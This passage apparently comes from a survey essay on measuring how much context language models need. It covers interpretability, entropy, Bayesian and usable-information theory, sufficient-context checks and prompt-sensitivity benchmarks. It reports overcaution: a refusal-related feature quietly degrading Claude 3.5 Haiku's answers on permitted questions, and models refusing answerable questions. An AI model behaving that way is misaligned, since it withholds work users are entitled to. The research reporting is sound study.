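Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one effect of context in much more detail in *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When they added a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. The statement did not make the model consistently choose the wrong option, which would have given a score near zero.

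The researchers used features from a learned dictionary to consider three explanations. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the statement usually hadn't changed which answer the model represented as correct. The attention heads that normally select an answer were often already drawing on the wrong option, which is evidence against a second explanation, that the model selected the right option and a later step reversed the choice.

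The third explanation was that features related to refusal interfered with these heads. Attention matches queries with keys from earlier positions. One feature in the queries was usually active when the model detected harm and offered an alternative, so the researchers called it "refuse and redirect". Combined with features for harmful phrases in the keys, it weakened the match between queries and keys. The right and wrong options then received similar attention, and the wrong one often received slightly more.

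When the researchers suppressed the refuse-and-redirect feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could provide, because the researchers proposed a mechanism and largely reversed the effect by interfering with that mechanism.

The account still has gaps. Making the wrong option seem more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but making the correct option seem less harmful didn't consistently restore the right answers, as it should have if harmful phrases were all that mattered on the key side. Some of the interaction also involved the part of the activations that the dictionary couldn't explain. Anthropic published the work as a preliminary result, comparable to something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

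The experiment was easier to analyze than a request for a whole page would be. The researchers could compare each question with and without the statement, they knew the right answer, and the model chose between only two options. They also already knew which attention heads usually selected the answer. With the page about Mercury, an added sentence could affect hundreds of word choices, each of which would influence later ones.

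It also shows that meeting a context need doesn't always mean adding information. The model answered every question correctly without the harmful statement. Adding the statement had a large effect, and removing it would have been the simplest way to restore the model's performance. The base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the statement included.

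## Formal measures of context need taken from a model's outputs

Anthropic's researchers could see the effect of the harmful statement on Claude 3.5 Haiku by counting its correct answers, without examining any features. Several formal measures of context similarly compute a number from a model's answers or output probabilities, so they don't require anyone to interpret its activations.

### Entropy

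Suppose someone gives a model the request "write a page about Mercury" 100 times, and gets 50 pages about the planet, 30 about the metal and 20 about the god. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For the Mercury request,

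H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits

The maximum entropy for three outcomes is 1.58 bits, so the request leaves the meaning almost completely open. If the user adds "for chemistry class" and the shares change to 2% planet, 97% metal and 1% god, the entropy falls to 0.22 bits. The added phrase has removed about 1.3 bits of uncertainty.

Conditional entropy is the average over all the prompts people might send, weighted by how often they send each one:

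H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | x)

Here Y is the meaning and X is the prompt. If half the users send the bare request and half add "for chemistry class", the conditional entropy is 0.85 bits.

Entropy is a seriously flawed measure of context need because it ignores which outcome has become likely. Suppose the parent from the homework example, who wants a page about the planet, adds "for science class", and the model then writes about the metal 97% of the time and the planet 2%. The entropy is again 0.22 bits, so by this measure the parent's addition was as good as the chemistry student's, even though it cut the share of pages about the planet from 50% to 2%.

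The result also depends on how people divide the outcomes. If they count the planet's orbit and its surface as separate topics, and each accounts for 25 pages, the same 100 pages have an entropy of 1.99 bits.

### Prompt informativeness

In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of how the information in a prompt affects the entropy of the answers. They treat answering as extracting the task and its details from the prompt, then determining the content of the answer, and then putting that content into words. Answers can vary because the prompt leaves out details, the model is imperfect, the task has no fixed answer (such as predicting a coin toss), or the same content can be worded in many ways.

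Differences in wording can affect the entropy more than differences in meaning do. If a model has 1,000 equally likely ways to write its page about the planet, the entropy of the exact texts is about 10 bits, even though the topic never changes. Someone therefore has to group the pages by meaning before calculating the entropy, and the result depends on how they group them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if a model has learned the three steps perfectly, the entropy of its answers falls as the prompt becomes more informative, meaning that it contains more of the details the task requires. Anyone applying the theorem must therefore already know what those details are, which is much of what a measure of context need should reveal.

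They also tested the idea on 100 multiple-choice medical questions. They removed more and more of each question's background, by sentence, fact or token, and sampled 100 answers each time. As they removed more, accuracy fell and entropy rose in every model. Gemma 2 27B with the full background did better than GPT-4o-mini with up to 80% of it, which illustrates that context need depends on the model as well as the task.

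Multiple-choice questions suit this method because the outcomes are just the listed options. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can give the same wrong answer nearly every time. They also found that adding irrelevant information could raise the entropy.

### Prompting as inference about a hidden task

A short phrase can change the probabilities this much if the model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, made this idea precise. They assume that each document in the training data has a hidden "concept", which is best thought of here as a task or type of text. A model that predicts the next token well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is an average over the possible tasks:

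P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The last factor follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To illustrate the rule, suppose that of 100,000 requests about Mercury, 50,000 concern the planet, 30,000 the metal and 20,000 the god. The phrase "for chemistry class" appears in 50 of the requests about the planet, 2,430 of those about the metal and 25 of those about the god. Of the 2,505 requests with the phrase, 97% are about the metal, 2% about the planet and 1% about the god. These are the probabilities that gave an entropy of 0.22 bits.

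Xie and colleagues were mainly interested in prompts made up of examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 could continue with "Polish". The examples suggest that the hidden task is to give each person's nationality rather than their occupation. If each example is four times as likely under the nationality task as under the occupation task, two examples multiply the odds in favour of nationality by 16, and five multiply them by 1,024.

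A list of unrelated people doesn't read like an ordinary biography, and this difference can mislead the model. Xie and colleagues therefore require the tasks to be distinguishable, meaning that each example provides more evidence about the task than the unnatural format can obscure. They prove that, with enough examples, the model's top answer matches the right one. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training data exactly and that the intended task is among those in the data.

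They also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. But larger networks did better than smaller ones even when both predicted the training text equally well. A theory that accounts only for the training text can't explain this difference.

### Ambiguity and identifiable tasks

In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure than entropy, defining a prompt's ambiguity as 1 minus the probability of its most likely task. The bare Mercury request has an ambiguity of 0.5, and adding "for chemistry class" reduces it to 0.03. They prove that more context reduces ambiguity on average, although a particular piece of context can increase it.

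They also work out when examples are guaranteed to help. Leaving aside interference between examples, their bound on the remaining ambiguity is

(cε)ᵐ × A

where A is the ambiguity of the request alone and m is the number of examples. The constant c is how many times more common the commonest task is than the rarest in the training data, and ε grows with the ambiguity of the request and of the examples. Suppose A is 0.5 and each example has an ambiguity of 0.1, which makes ε about 0.22. If c is 3, five examples bring the bound down to 0.07. If c is 5, cε is greater than 1, so the bound grows with each example and guarantees nothing. Clear examples may therefore fail to overcome a strong habit from training.

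These results are hard to apply to real models. The proof uses a single-layer network whose width grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the document length plus one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and documents ten tokens long, the width would be on the order of 10⁵¹. Also, nobody can observe the probabilities used to define ambiguity, which belong to the process that generated the training text.

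Ambiguity has the same flaw as entropy, since the most likely task may not be the one the user wants. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model had to pick the even number from each pair. When the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model was right 94% of the time. When the second example was [4, 3] → 4, the examples also fitted the rule "pick the first number", and accuracy fell to 0%. If the model had only been unsure between the two rules, it should have got some answers right.

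A prompt can also fail because the model can't do the task. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) separates this failure from cases where the model can do the task but can't identify the intended task from the prompt. More context is needed only in the second case. The limits the paper derives depend on how much information about the task the system extracts from the prompt, which can be less than the prompt contains.

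### Is the model really doing Bayesian inference?

Real language models may not follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian reasoner who gives the planet a 50% chance can't expect the next piece of evidence to raise that to 60% on average, since the reasoner should then have said 60% already. This requirement is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research showing that language models violate it, and tests for Bayesian behaviour one task at a time.

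Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that a model can come arbitrarily close to the training distribution in Xie and colleagues' theory and still fail to learn from examples in a prompt. Lists of examples are so rare in that distribution that getting them wrong barely affects the average loss.

Small networks trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's illustrate the general point. The networks were tested on prompts that broke this pattern, such as "abaa", to see whether the completed string still had equal numbers of a's and b's. An ordinary network succeeded 43.7% of the time. Networks that had also trained on helpful or harmful extra data reached the same loss on normal strings but had very different success rates on the broken ones.

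The Bayesian account may still be a useful approximation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to large models in practical use and tries to explain the effects of in-context examples and activation steering within one framework. But anyone who wants the probability of the planet reading has to measure it for the specific model, because a model can predict text well without updating as Bayes' rule requires.

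### Usable information

The same phrase can be informative to one reader and useless to another. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an intercepted message in code. In standard information theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it. Real readers have limited computing power, so decoding the message helps them.

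Their definition therefore starts with a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right outcome) that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a more limited set, processing X can increase the usable information. For example, a small model might not know that "Hg" is the chemical symbol for mercury. Replacing "a page on Mercury (Hg)" with "a page on mercury, the metal" would give that model usable information, although a chemist would learn nothing new. Rewording a prompt can therefore sometimes meet a context need.

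*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) adapts the definition to single cases. For an input x and the right outcome y, the pointwise value is

PVI = log₂ P(y with x) − log₂ P(y without x)

The starting point is the bare Mercury request, and x is the phrase "for chemistry class". For a student who wants the metal, the phrase raises the probability of the right meaning from 0.3 to 0.97, so its value is 1.69 bits. For a parent who wants the planet, it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.02, so its value is −4.64 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would do better to ignore the input.

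Pointwise V-usable information corrects the flaw in entropy, but only if one knows which meaning is right. The original method also required training the model with and without the input. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) replaces this training with prompting, so one can apply the measure to an existing model without changing it.

In Xu and colleagues' theory, usable information can't be negative on average, because they require the reader to be able to ignore X. A chatbot doesn't have that option, since every token in the prompt goes through the network. An addition to the prompt can therefore make a chatbot's answers worse on average, as the harmful statement did with Claude.

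*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) applies a related idea to whole texts. It defines a prompt's value, for a particular output and model, as the reduction in bits needed to make the model produce that output. If a prompt raises the chance of getting one exact page from 1 in 2⁴⁰ to 1 in 2³⁰, its value is roughly 10 bits. This could be calculated for any one page about Mercury, but the parent doesn't have an exact page in mind. Thousands of different pages would do, and a prompt that made one of them much more likely might make most of the others less likely.

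### How far back a model has to look

*Short-Context Dominance* defines minimal context length as the smallest number of recent tokens a model needs to predict the next token correctly and confidently. The prediction is correct if the model's top choice is the token that comes next in the document, and confident if that choice's probability is at least 0.2 higher than the second choice's. If the model gives "orbit" a probability of 0.45 and "surface" 0.30, the gap is only 0.15, so the model needs more context even if "orbit" is right.

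The study used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B. The shorter texts were news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories from Reddit, and the longer ones were government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. The researchers took 100 documents from each of these six collections and 100 positions from each document. They gave the model the 32 tokens before each position, then added earlier tokens until both conditions held. In the longer documents, with up to 7,000 tokens available, 75–80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

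The researchers included only positions where the model was right and confident with the full text, so this result doesn't establish that models need very little context. It leaves out positions where the model needed information that the document didn't contain, which are the ones that matter most to someone deciding what to add to a prompt.

The measure also counts every token between the prediction and the information it depends on. If the words "for an eight-year-old" appear 3,000 tokens before a word whose choice depends on them, the minimal context length is over 3,000 tokens, although the model needed only that phrase. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) also points out that a token's predictability differs from its importance to the task.

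A second version of the measure doesn't need the true next token. It finds the shortest stretch of recent text that gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the full text. Short contexts were still often enough, but less often than with the first version. Under a stricter definition of "nearly the same", many predictions needed either very little of the text or almost all of it.

This version led to a practical test that compared the model's probabilities given the last 32 tokens with those given the full text, and flagged positions where the two differed greatly. The test caught 80–90% of the positions that depended on distant text and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the others. It could show which words of a finished page depended on the parent's instructions, but not which instructions the parent had forgotten to give.

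### Whether the documents contain the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask in *Sufficient Context* whether the documents that a system attaches to a user's question contain enough information to answer it. They call the context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. A judge doesn't need to know the true answer to apply this test, so it can be used on new questions.

For example, a document stating that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to answer the question "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. The document would be sufficient if it also said that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

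Their treatment of ambiguous questions is more debatable. If someone asks which sport Mia plays, and the documents mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, Joren and colleagues count the context as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. By the same reasoning, one article on the planet and one on the metal would be sufficient for a question about Mercury's density, although the user hasn't said which Mercury they mean.

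Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of whether the context was sufficient in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three standard datasets, and found that models still made mistakes when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, models were right 35–62% of the time, mostly because they had learned the answers in training, but also because they guessed correctly on yes/no questions.

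Extra documents also made models less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, wanted to detect missing evidence before a model writes anything. They argue that whether evidence is sufficient depends on the question and the passages, not on which model reads them. Sufficiency is therefore different from context need. If a model already knows when the director of *Parasite* was born, a user who asks for the date doesn't need to supply it, but passages that leave it out are still insufficient evidence.

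There are good reasons not to let the model that answers a question decide whether it has the context it needs. Chen and colleagues told 12 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents didn't contain the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions, and they refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose answers were in the documents.

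Chen and colleagues took unusual care over construct validity. On one well-known dataset, counting how many of a question's words appeared in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. The score dropped to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the same subject as the passage, so a test could do very well at ruling out unrelated questions while measuring only shared vocabulary.

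The paper's own method combines three checks: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the passages sufficient when it reads them together. Given sufficient and insufficient versions of the same case, the method ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model asked directly. On its worst dataset the figure was 68.4%, which is too low to rely on for individual questions. But the method takes only 36.5 milliseconds per question, so a system could use it to decide when to search again.

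*S2G-RAG* (2026) goes beyond a yes/no verdict by having the judge list the missing items, which shows what to add. Its instructions forbid vague entries such as "need more information". They also tell the judge to use only the documents, so the list can include facts that the answering model already has.

### Removing information from longer tasks

All these measures are easiest to use when there is one right answer or a short list of options. For longer tasks, researchers can start with a complete set of instructions, remove one part and measure how much worse the model performs. *LHAW* (2026) does this by deleting a detail or replacing it with a vaguer phrase, such as "the file" for a file's name. It alters only details that could make the task fail if the model guessed them wrongly.

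*AM-Bench* (2026) compares the effects of removing three kinds of information from AI agents' tasks or making that information unclear. When the goal was unclear, the agents' completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When background information was unclear, they used an average of 66,600 more tokens, perhaps because they had to search for and compare data sources. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73.0 points. When the constraints were removed entirely, the agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run broke the constraints.

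The reading age is a constraint on the homework page. If the parent leaves it out, the model will probably still produce a complete page about Mercury, with no sign of failure. A measure based on whether the model finishes, or on how consistent its pages are, could miss the problem.

These tests come closest to measuring context need as a parent would understand it, but they require complete instructions to start from and a way to check the results, neither of which the parent has.

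### What each measure depends on

| Measure | What the result is relative to | Can one know it before the model answers? | Does it work for open-ended tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers | Model, list of meanings, person or program sorting the answers | No, it takes many sample answers | Only after someone sorts the answers by meaning |
| Task ambiguity | Set of possible tasks and how common each is | Only in theory, because nobody can observe the probabilities | Untested |
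| Pointwise usable information | Model, starting prompt, outcome the user wants | Needs the model's probabilities, but not a full answer | Only for outcomes the user can specify |
| Minimal context length | Model, document, confidence threshold | No, it needs the true next token | Measures single tokens, not the quality of a page |
| Sufficient context | Question, documents, judge | Yes | Tested on factual questions |
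| Removing information | Model, full instructions, checks on the result | No | Yes, if the checks cover what matters |

### Do these measures already suffice?

The best argument for relying on output measures is that most people want good answers, not an explanation of the network. A company whose chatbot answers questions about its HR policies can check whether the retrieved documents are sufficient, search again if they aren't, and test the answers against known cases, all without a list of the network's features. For the homework page, a few dozen trial runs would show which meaning of "Mercury" the model tends to choose, and pointwise usable information would measure how much a given phrase helps. Google DeepMind's team likewise solved Gemini's shutdown problem by changing the prompt.

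Output measures also avoid several problems with internal ones. An entropy of 0.22 bits over the three meanings doesn't depend on the angle between two directions or on the random starting point of a sparse autoencoder.

The main argument against these measures is that someone must first supply the hardest part of the answer. Measuring entropy requires a list of meanings, measuring usable information requires the correct meaning, and removal tests require complete instructions. For example, a parent who hasn't thought about reading age won't sort the pages by it.

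Searching for the smallest sufficient addition would also take a lot of work. Suppose the parent can think of ten details that might matter, such as the child's age, the length and the topics from class. They can be combined in 1,024 ways, so sampling 100 pages for each would produce 102,400 pages to grade. A more efficient search would need far fewer, but the parent would have to repeat it for a new model, and perhaps for the same details in different words.

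The case for these measures is strong for factual questions with documents attached, because a system can apply them before it answers and check the results afterwards. The case is much weaker for open-ended work. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only question answering, and their definition doesn't carry over easily because it requires only that a plausible answer exists. Almost any request for a page about Mercury has one. A judge that lists missing items could flag that the parent didn't give the child's age, but only if someone had already decided that a page for the wrong age doesn't count as an answer.

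## Experiments that vary the wording, length and order of prompts

Researchers have also run many experiments that change how a prompt presents information without adding or removing any. They keep the task the same, change one property of the prompt, such as its wording, its length or the order of its parts, and compare the model's scores. If nothing else differs and the gap between the scores is too large to be due to chance, the change in the prompt caused the gap for that model and task.

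Suppose a researcher asks two models for the homework page in four ways, all containing the same information, and grades 100 pages from each model for each wording. The invented results below are percentages of acceptable pages:

| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Write a page about the planet Mercury for an eight-year-old. | 71 | 90 |
| My child is eight and needs a page on the planet Mercury. | 69 | 88 |
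| TOPIC: planet Mercury. LENGTH: one page. AGE: 8. | 70 | 62 |
| planet mercury, 1 page, age 8 | 70 | 40 |
| **Average** | 70 | 70 |
| **Range** | 2 | 50 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.7 | 20.5 |

The range is the best score minus the worst. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference between each score and the model's average. For model B, the differences are 20, 18, −8 and −30, their squares average 422, and the square root is 20.5. The two models have the same average, but a parent who types in the fourth style would get an acceptable page from model B less than half the time. With 100 pages and a true success rate of 70%, a score typically varies by 4 or 5 points by chance alone, so model A's range of 2 is no evidence that wording affects it.

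The range can also miss instability. Suppose a model gets only the first of two questions right with one wording, and only the second right with another. It scores 50% both times, so the range is zero, yet both results have flipped. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, therefore divide the variance of the individual results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within each question across prompts

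In this example, the model gets each question right half the time, so the questions don't differ in accuracy and the prompts account for all the variance. If the model had got the first question right and the second wrong with both wordings, the prompts would account for none of it.

### Early findings on format and wording

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with evaluating language models, reports that the accuracy of LLaMA 2 13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points across 53 tasks, but a gap of 56 points on its worst task. Sclar and colleagues found that formatting still affected accuracy in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included more examples.

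According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed which models performed best. Bowen Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst paraphrased prompts for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which scored 9.38% with the worst.

### How much of the spread came from grading

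These experiments can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right answer that the grading software marked wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such grading errors explained much of the spread in scores. Some tests compare only the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, not what it writes. Others require exact wording, so a reply of "the second option" could be marked wrong when the answer key has "B".

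Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's scores under the probability method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, the ordinary grading software, which already recognised equivalent expressions, gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the problem was crude grading rules and not automatic grading in general.

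Human graders marked answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 templates, and they agreed with most of the judge's verdicts. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. This rose to 48% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates matter little. That is fair for a benchmark average, but someone who asks a single question once could still get a wrong answer because of the template used.

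### Sensitivity in newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice datasets. They made four kinds of change. They damaged words with typos and misplaced spaces, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks and blank lines, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the datasets:

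| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The models had to reply with the letter of an option, so unusually phrased answers are less likely to explain these drops than the drops Hua and colleagues investigated. But the figures are the worst of several results, so they partly reflect bad luck. The paraphrases may also have been unusually easy, because a language model wrote them and may have tidied up the language.

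By the variance measure, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open models' results and over a quarter in the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these shares include any random variation between runs and are upper limits on the prompts' effect.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that changing the prompt barely affected scores. He gave eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The three prompts were a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert tutor and a method for eliminating options, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4's scores varied just as little. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to help, although a bad prompt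 could still have lowered them. Two small models that scored around 60% also showed no significant differences, but their results varied too much to rule out small effects.

Chance can easily look like sensitivity to the prompt. On a single test of 77 questions, one of those small models scored 53.2% with the plain prompt and 70.1% when it had to give only a letter. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7%.

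The two studies are compatible. Ku changed the instructions but not the questions, and his models reasoned at length, whereas GPT-5 did very little reasoning in the *Brittlebench* tests. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step about questions with damaged words, the average loss shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that interpret medical images and also found that stronger models were more consistent. Across prompts with four equivalent wordings and several patient histories, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had agreement scores of 0.964 and 0.947, where 1 is perfect agreement. Several weaker models often changed their predictions.

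The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to current models. A parent who rephrases a clear request to a strong model probably doesn't need to worry much, as long as the new wording keeps the same information. However, these tests graded short answers, not whole pages.

### The order of options and documents

Reordering a prompt changes only the position of its words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every multiple-choice question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap in scores between the best and worst positions. With five worked examples, the gap was 56.9 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. The examples may have encouraged a preference for certain letters, because their correct answers may not have been evenly distributed. With no examples and an instruction to think step by step, Qwen3 1.7B's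 gap fell to 5.1 points.

English results don't necessarily carry over to other languages. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic.

Order matters in longer prompts too. Earlier research had found that models often overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Li and colleagues tested for this by giving models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moving that document between five positions. In English, the gap between positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B and between 2 and 4 points for the larger models. With 500 questions per language, chance could account for much of a gap of 2 to 4 points. The effect was larger in some other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

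### Longer prompts with the same facts

Irrelevant text in a prompt should ideally make no difference to a model that has the facts it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this by inserting filler between the facts and the question. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the facts and question exactly. When unrelated essays extended the prompts to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

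The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then blocked attention to the filler, so that the model could use only the facts and the question. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on the general-knowledge problems and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming problems. In another test, they put the spaces first and kept the facts next to the question, and accuracy still dropped by up to 20 points.

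This is strong evidence that length itself worsened the performance of the two small open models in the study. Larger commercial models were usually less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. All these models are now old.

Tests of more models also tend to find a decline as prompts get longer. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that fact-checking accuracy was generally lower with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000, even though the evidence was present. Two Qwen3 models, however, did worst at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss among 26 models was 10.4 points when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Many models also became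 more likely to invent answers about things the documents didn't mention.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to a million tokens and gave 26 models a combined score for performance at all lengths up to a limit. Raising the limit from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered this score by an average of 24.3%, with declines ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. The decline also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving information fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt was still 98 at the higher limit. These figures don't isolate the effect of length, because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model, which could remove the facts it needed.

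*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) found no clear effect of prompt length in two newer models. The models had to work out whether a chain of citations connected two scientific papers, using reference lists scattered through unrelated text. As the prompt grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant. But with at most 100 questions per setting, the test could easily have missed a real decline of that size. It also can't show how accuracy changes between a short prompt and one of 200,000 tokens.

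The number of steps in the chain had a much clearer effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 83–87% of the time when the chain linked up to 16 papers, but only 59% when it linked 32. The prompt contained all the necessary references in both cases.

### Why "more" and "enough" are different quantities

Whether a shorter prompt helps depends on what someone removes. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, shortened the same prompts in two ways. The first cut text from the middle, whatever it contained. The second kept the relevant text and removed only filler. In one dataset, BABILong, simple facts about people and objects are scattered through passages from novels. The table shows the share of correct answers with the full text and after each kind of cut to a quarter of its length:

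| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Only filler removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 31% | 95% |

Removing the middle of the prompt left the full set of facts intact in fewer than 1% of cases, so the results for that cut don't show that models need long prompts. When the facts survived, the shorter prompt helped the two weaker models and made no significant difference to the stronger ones. One exception was a dataset of long conversations, where Sonnet lost 11 points even though Arjmandi had kept the relevant exchanges.

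Having more context, usually measured in tokens, is different from having enough, which depends on whether the prompt contains what the task requires. Arjmandi makes the second idea precise by defining the relevant part of a prompt as a smallest set of passages that determines the right answer. Adding filler makes a prompt longer without supplying anything the task requires. A parent could paste in a whole chapter about Mercury and still not mention the child's age, whereas the six words "the planet Mercury, for an eight-year-old" might be enough. In some tasks, such as finding the most frequent word in a list, every item is relevant, so there is no filler to remove.

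Arjmandi's definition, like Chen and colleagues' notion of sufficient evidence, doesn't depend on which model reads the prompt, so it doesn't measure context need. Given only a quarter of the text, with all the facts that settle the answer, GPT-5.5 was right 95% of the time and Haiku 28%, so those facts were enough in practice only for GPT-5.5. Minimal context length, by contrast, counts any filler between a prediction and the information needed to make it.

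### Training with longer contexts

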